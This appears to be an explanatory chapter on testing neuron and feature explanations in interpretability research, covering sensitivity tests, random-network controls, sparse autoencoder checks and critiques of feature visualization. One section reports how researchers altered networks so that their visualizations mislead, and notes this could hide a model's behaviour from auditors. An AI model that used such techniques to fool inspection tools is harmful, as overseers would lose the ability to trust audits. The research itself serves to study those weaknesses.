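In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) ran this test on neurons in small language models trained on children's stories. Neurons in ordinary networks scored between 0.565 and 0.667. In a network that allows only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer to be active at once, they scored 0.866. The test can therefore expose descriptions that sound good but predict little, which are apparently the norm for neurons in ordinary networks.

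The test is much weaker against descriptions that are too broad. The texts that don't activate the direction are usually random, so "famous landmarks" would pick out texts about the Golden Gate Bridge almost as well as the bridge's own name. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) found that many common metrics gave the same score even after massive changes to the concept labels. The test is also limited by its dataset. If the held-out texts come from Quora, "questions about the meaning of songs" might do well for neuron 221, and only text from elsewhere would show that the description doesn't hold outside Quora.

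### Sampling the whole range of activations

Researchers increasingly sample from the whole range of activations, as the curve study did, but the examples they get depend on how they divide that range. Bricken and colleagues used 11 intervals of equal width between zero and the maximum. If the maximum is 11 and 90 percent of activations are below 1, the lowest interval holds 90 percent of the cases but supplies only one example in 11. The critic of the Golden Gate Bridge name suggested that Anthropic state what fraction of the activations each interval holds. Researchers can also divide the activations into groups with equal numbers of cases, which gives a better picture of typical behaviour.

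In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) took five texts from each of four such groups for each of 16,384 directions in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Three language models described each direction, and each description received three different scores. Three experts then used the team's software to judge the results. They classed 45 to 51 percent of the directions as well explained and most of the others as noisy, meaning their texts had no coherent pattern. A rule based only on the scores classed 58 percent of the noisy directions as well explained.

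The 45 to 51 percent figure is a rough estimate. Each expert gave a final label to only about 100 directions, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest. In a separate check, the classifier's labels were much less accurate than the experts' own. The 58 percent figure comes from that check, for which one researcher decided the correct labels with help from a language model.

Sampling texts from the whole range of activations exposes explanations that fit only the strongest ones. But the direction fires on every sampled text, so the sample can't reveal texts that fit the explanation but don't make the direction fire.

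### Writing new text to see whether the direction fires

The same critic suggested searching a large body of text for the words "Golden Gate Bridge" and counting how often the direction fires on them. Researchers call this sensitivity, and Templeton and colleagues said they found it difficult to measure at scale.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure sensitivity using generated text. They give a language model 15 texts that activate a direction and ask it to write ten more like them. They then run the new texts through the original network, and the sensitivity is the share that activate the direction. The prompt doesn't include a description of the direction. In early trials, adding one made the new texts less likely to activate the direction, apparently because automatic descriptions are often too general.

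Of 1,347 directions whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on the prediction test, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check whether the new texts were bad imitations, human judges compared 62 of the failures with the original examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79 percent of these indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of the texts that did activate the direction.

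Only about 6 percent of well-described directions had low sensitivity. However, the researchers had already excluded nearly four fifths of the directions they sampled, because these fired too rarely or didn't fire reliably on shortened texts. The method also can't detect a direction's second meaning, because every new text imitates examples the researchers already have.

### Comparing with a random network

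In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results in AI research and recommends running the same analysis on networks with random weights. As few as 20 random networks can be enough. If the trained network scores higher than all of them, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, just under the usual 5 percent threshold.

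In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained and random versions of Pythia, a family of language models. They made the random versions by replacing the weights with random numbers of similar size. They then trained sparse autoencoders on each version's activations and had a language model describe the features and score the descriptions. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they fed the trained network fresh noise in place of each token, so that a repeated word never gave the same input twice, and the scores fell nearly to chance.

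The high scores for random networks are valid. A random network still starts from the same numbers each time it reads the word "file", so a direction can respond reliably to that word. The description is then correct, but it has nothing to do with what the network learned. Bricken and colleagues had shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and found many such single-word directions, but little else that was interpretable. Heap and colleagues saw a similar difference when they measured how many different tokens a direction responds to. In random networks, a direction often responded to only one or a few tokens, while in trained networks the number grew in the deeper layers.

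Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. Its descriptions scored 0.87, against 0.90 for a fully trained one. But the randomized autoencoder was still partly trained. Its directions could move up to 37 degrees from their random starting points, and the part that determines when each one fires trained freely. When the researchers set that second part randomly and left it untrained, only about 30 percent of the directions scored above 0.7. They present the result as a criticism of the scores, not as a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

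Comparing a trained network with one that has random weights identifies explanations that don't depend on training. But if several explanations fit the trained network better than the random one, the comparison can't show which is correct. All three explanations of neuron 221 might pass this test, for example. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that several incompatible explanations often fit equally well.

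## The case against trusting synthesized images

The BERT illusion came from real sentences, the kind of input the model was built for. Synthesized images add another problem because a network may process them quite differently from any photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues make the most thorough case against relying on these images in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024). They alter a network so that its visualizations mislead, measure how an ordinary network processes visualizations, and prove that a neuron's highest and lowest activations reveal little about its other activations.

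### A network altered to show the Mona Lisa

Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a neuron's visualization without changing how the neuron behaves on relevant test data. To show that feature visualization is unreliable in this sense, they altered a trained InceptionV1. The altered neurons responded to photographs much as before, but their visualizations showed whatever the researchers chose, including the Mona Lisa. This was possible because synthesized images look so unlike photographs, at every stage of the search, that a network can tell the two apart and respond differently to each.

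Altering the visualizations of the whole last layer reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs only slightly, from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. The altered network gave the same answer as the original for 98.6 percent of photographs from a collection that shares no classes with ImageNet. In another image classifier, ResNet-50, a second kind of alteration gave all 512 neurons in a layer nearly the same visualization without changing the accuracy.

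This proves that a visualization can be completely disconnected from what a neuron does with photographs. The researchers built the disconnection in deliberately, so it isn't evidence that ordinary networks have such neurons. But ordinary training doesn't rule them out, because it never includes synthesized images and so doesn't directly control how neurons respond to them. A milder mismatch could arise by accident.

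The result bears more directly on audits, because a company might want to hide something about its model, and a regulator who didn't train the model can't simply trust its visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues concede that any particular trick is easy to detect once it is known, but they expect new tricks to follow. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, later manipulated visualizations without changing a network's architecture. They recommend comparing each visualization with the photographs that activate the neuron most. This comparison is worth making but isn't conclusive, because other researchers have manipulated top-activating photographs too.

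### Following a visualization through the layers

Geirhos and colleagues devised a sanity check to find out whether unaltered networks have a similar problem, and ran it on the standard InceptionV1. They used neurons in the last layer because each is trained to respond to one known class, such as cats. If the image synthesized for the cat neuron shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

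For each layer, they measured how similar the activations for two images were, using a rank correlation. This is high when the neurons that are most active for one image are also the most active for the other. They then rescaled the result:

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{vis}}$ is the average correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{same}}$ is the average between two photographs of the same class, and $r_{\text{diff}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes. A cat visualization scores 1 if it resembles a cat photograph as much as another cat photograph does, and 0 if it resembles a cat photograph no more than an aeroplane photograph does. For example, if two cat photographs correlate at 0.5 in some layer, a cat and an aeroplane at 0.3, and the visualization and a cat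 at 0.32, the score is 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1.

Comparing all the test photographs would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the team sampled ten classes and made ten visualizations for each. The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. This goes further than their experiment supports, since they tested only last-layer neurons in one network. The Circuits thread's best evidence concerns hidden-layer neurons, such as curve detectors. Curve detectors are only a few layers from the pixels, so a visualization and a photograph have much less opportunity to activate them through different paths in the network.

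The rise in the last third can also be interpreted in more than one way. The visualization may contain the right parts of a cat in the wrong colours and textures, which would matter less in later layers. Geirhos and colleagues accept that such low-level differences would be harmless, but argue that the middle layers already respond to parts of objects, so the similarity should appear there. They add that similar activations in late layers may still come from different routes through the network. Some rise is expected in any case, because the search optimizes the image to activate a neuron in the last layer.

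The measure may also exaggerate the difference. It apparently compares activations position by position, since the largest layer contributes 802,816 values. Visualizations often repeat fragments across the frame, while photographers tend to center the cat, so a visualization with the right features in unusual places would score lower.

A reviewer asked whether visualizations fail only because they are unusual images, so the team recalculated the two baselines with photographs from two other collections, including the one that shares no classes with ImageNet. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other much more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs. This isn't quite the right control, because it compares unusual photographs with each other rather than with ordinary ones. The team also acknowledges that visualizations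 may be far more unusual than the photographs in either collection.

Even with these reservations, the experiment undermines the assumption that any image which strongly activates the cat neuron does so in the same way as images of cats. A researcher who makes that assumption now needs evidence for it.

Passing the check, however, proves little. Top-activating photographs pass automatically because they are photographs, and they can still mislead. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a network trained on data where every cow stands on grass, and a neuron in it that responds to grass. A realistic visualization of a cow on grass would pass, but viewers would probably conclude that the neuron detects cows.

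### What the extremes leave open

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method, including a better way of synthesizing images, can guarantee reliable predictions if it only finds the images with the highest and lowest activations.

They treat a neuron as a function $f$ that takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1. They assume the visualization works perfectly, so a researcher has the images with the highest and lowest activations and knows both values. They then ask whether the researcher can predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$.

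Take the simplest possible image, a single pixel with a brightness $x$ between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

$$f(x) = x^{10} \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(x) = 1 - (1 - x)^{10}$$

Both functions increase steadily from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, so the two neurons have identical visualizations. But at $x = 0.5$, $f$ is about 0.001 and $g$ is about 0.999. Any prediction the researcher makes for this pixel will be wrong by at least 0.499 for one of the neurons. The safest guess is 0.5, which the researcher could make without looking at either image.

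Suppose the researcher also knows that the function is a straight line, $f(x) = ax + b$. Since $f(0) = 0$, $b$ must be 0, and since $f(1) = 1$, $a$ must be 1. The function is therefore $f(x) = x$, and the researcher can predict every value.

Geirhos and colleagues worked out which assumptions about a neuron make its extremes informative. In the table, "no" means they proved that no guarantee is possible.

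| What the researcher knows about the function | Can they predict the activation for any new image? | Can they tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, even a trained one | No | No |
| It is made of straight pieces | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (curves upwards like a bowl) | No | No |
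| Its steepness has a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is a straight-line function of several pixels | No | No |
| It is a straight-line function of one pixel | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

An example with two pixels shows why the result for several pixels holds. Suppose one neuron's activation is the brightness of the left pixel, and another's is the darkness of the right pixel. Both neurons are at their maximum when the left pixel is white and the right one is black, and at their minimum when the colours are reversed. But when both pixels are white, the first neuron is at its maximum and the second is at its minimum.

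### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that, in the worst case, a researcher's predictions about any neuron could fail for another function with the same extremes. It doesn't show how often training produces such functions. In experiments by Borowski and colleagues, people who saw synthesized images predicted activations better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues consider this consistent with the theorem. They think the viewers' guesses happened to suit those neurons and would have been wrong for others with the same extremes, and that nobody knows in advance which kind of neuron they have.

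That is true of arbitrary functions, which training on photographs doesn't produce. If training usually produces neurons that match people's guesses, visualizations can be useful without a guarantee. The team leaves open whether it does, but points out that its counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn.

Geirhos and colleagues extend the same reasoning to top-activating photographs, since two functions can share their top five or ten inputs and still differ nearby. If we assume nothing about a function, no finite number of tests determines its value on untested inputs. The theorem is therefore a poor reason to prefer photographs to visualizations, but a better reason to study the weights, because they define the function completely and a researcher who understands them is no longer dealing with a black box. Geirhos and colleagues also conclude that reliable explanations require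 more knowledge of the network's structure.

Geirhos and colleagues define understanding a neuron as being able to predict its activation for every possible image, including static, which is a demanding standard. "Curve detector" is a useful description of neuron 3b:379 because it predicts the strong activations, even though it reveals little about the weak ones. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that "understanding" has no single definition, and they chose theirs because researchers had promised that visualizations would reveal what a network is looking for. Their easier test, which only requires predicting whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, is nearer to what most researchers want, but it too requires a correct answer for every image.

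Real feature visualization differs from the idealized version in two further ways. The search may miss the true maximum, which makes prediction harder. But researchers also regularize their images, which the team notes could make reliable prediction possible for straight-line functions.

The theory suggests that neurons that behave more like straight-line functions should be easier to interpret. The team tested this on 84 neurons, using earlier measurements of how well people could interpret them. Starting the search from a photograph, they measured how sharply the gradient changed direction. Neurons with smaller changes in the first steps were easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.36 in the expected direction. But a second measure, covering the whole search, showed no relationship, so support for the theory is weak.

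### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualization for exploring what a neuron might respond to, but not for confirming an explanation. They also recommend that anyone who proposes a new visualization method run the sanity check on it, and that researchers combine visualizations with other evidence, such as photographs from a dataset.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had made many similar points in 2017. They had also worked this way with their fur neuron, forming an explanation from synthesized images and then finding support for it in photographs.

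The two sides disagree about whether a synthesized image is evidence of what causes a neuron to activate. The Circuits researchers counted such images among their seven arguments for curve detectors, whereas Geirhos and colleagues would use them only to suggest the hypothesis. The disagreement matters little for the curve detectors, because the drawings and the weights support the same explanation, but it matters much more when researchers have only pictures.

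### Newer methods and the sanity check

Researchers are still extending feature visualization. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) adapts it to diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. *DEXTER* (2025) uses a diffusion model to produce realistic images that activate chosen neurons in an image classifier.

Görgün and colleagues did not run the sanity check on VITAL, their method for matching the statistics of real images. They tested whether the network assigns each image to the right class. ResNet-50 did so for 99.9 percent of VITAL's images and 21.3 percent of those made with a version of the 2017 method. A separate model recognised 66.6 percent of VITAL's images and 6.7 percent of the older method's. In one of their human studies, 42 people answered questions about nine neurons in hidden layers and were right 95 percent of the time with VITAL and 87 percent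 with the older method.

These results show that the pictures are clearer and probably more informative, but not that the network processes them as it does photographs. One of the team's own experiments shows that the classification score reveals little. VITAL normally draws on 50 photographs of the class, and the team contaminated this set with 20 images from outside the class. The network still classified 99.9 percent of the resulting pictures correctly, while the separate model's score fell from 66.6 to 47.3 percent.

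VITAL would probably do better on the sanity check than older methods, because it adjusts the image until the activations it produces in several layers resemble those of real photographs. A high score isn't certain, because VITAL matches the distribution of activations in each channel but not their positions in the image. A high score would also be less impressive, because VITAL optimizes for something close to what the check measures.

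*Feature Accentuation* (2024) does include the check, but has the same difficulty. The method starts from a photograph instead of noise and exaggerates whatever activates the neuron, with a penalty for moving too far from the photograph's activations in an intermediate layer. Ordinary visualizations again scored badly. The accentuated images passed, and on average they were more similar to photographs of their class than those photographs were to each other. Without the penalty, the images became more like ordinary visualizations, so the penalty accounts for much of their success.

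The same paper shows how a natural-looking image can mislead. When the researchers exaggerated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, bus-like features appeared, although the network had not associated anything in the original with a bus. They therefore add a map of which parts of the photograph contributed to the activation. Accentuated images gave a small gain in a hard test, which used photographs that activate a neuron for an unusual reason. People predicted activations correctly 58.4 percent of the time with accentuated images, 55.9 percent with top-activating photographs and 50.3 percent with no explanation.

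Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, stop looking for the maximum and draw a range of images from the distribution

$$q(x) \propto p(x) \, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is how likely the image is among natural images, $s(x)$ is its activation, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the activation counts. If $\beta$ is 1, raising the activation by 1 makes an image about 2.7 times as likely to appear as its natural frequency alone would. This partly answers the complaint that a maximum reveals little about other activations. But a diffusion model supplies the idea of what is natural, so a viewer may again be unsure which details come from the network under study.

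Generated images can also help confirm an explanation if researchers make them from the explanation rather than from the neuron. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, turns a written hypothesis about a neuron into prompts for an image generator. If the hypothesis is right, the neuron's predicted response to the best of these images should rank near the top of its responses to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and images of what supposedly suppresses the neuron should rank near the bottom. As a control, the researchers apply the same shifts, rotations and changes of scale to random photographs. A wrong hypothesis can fail this test, whereas an image optimized to activate a neuron will usually activate it whatever the researcher believes about the neuron.
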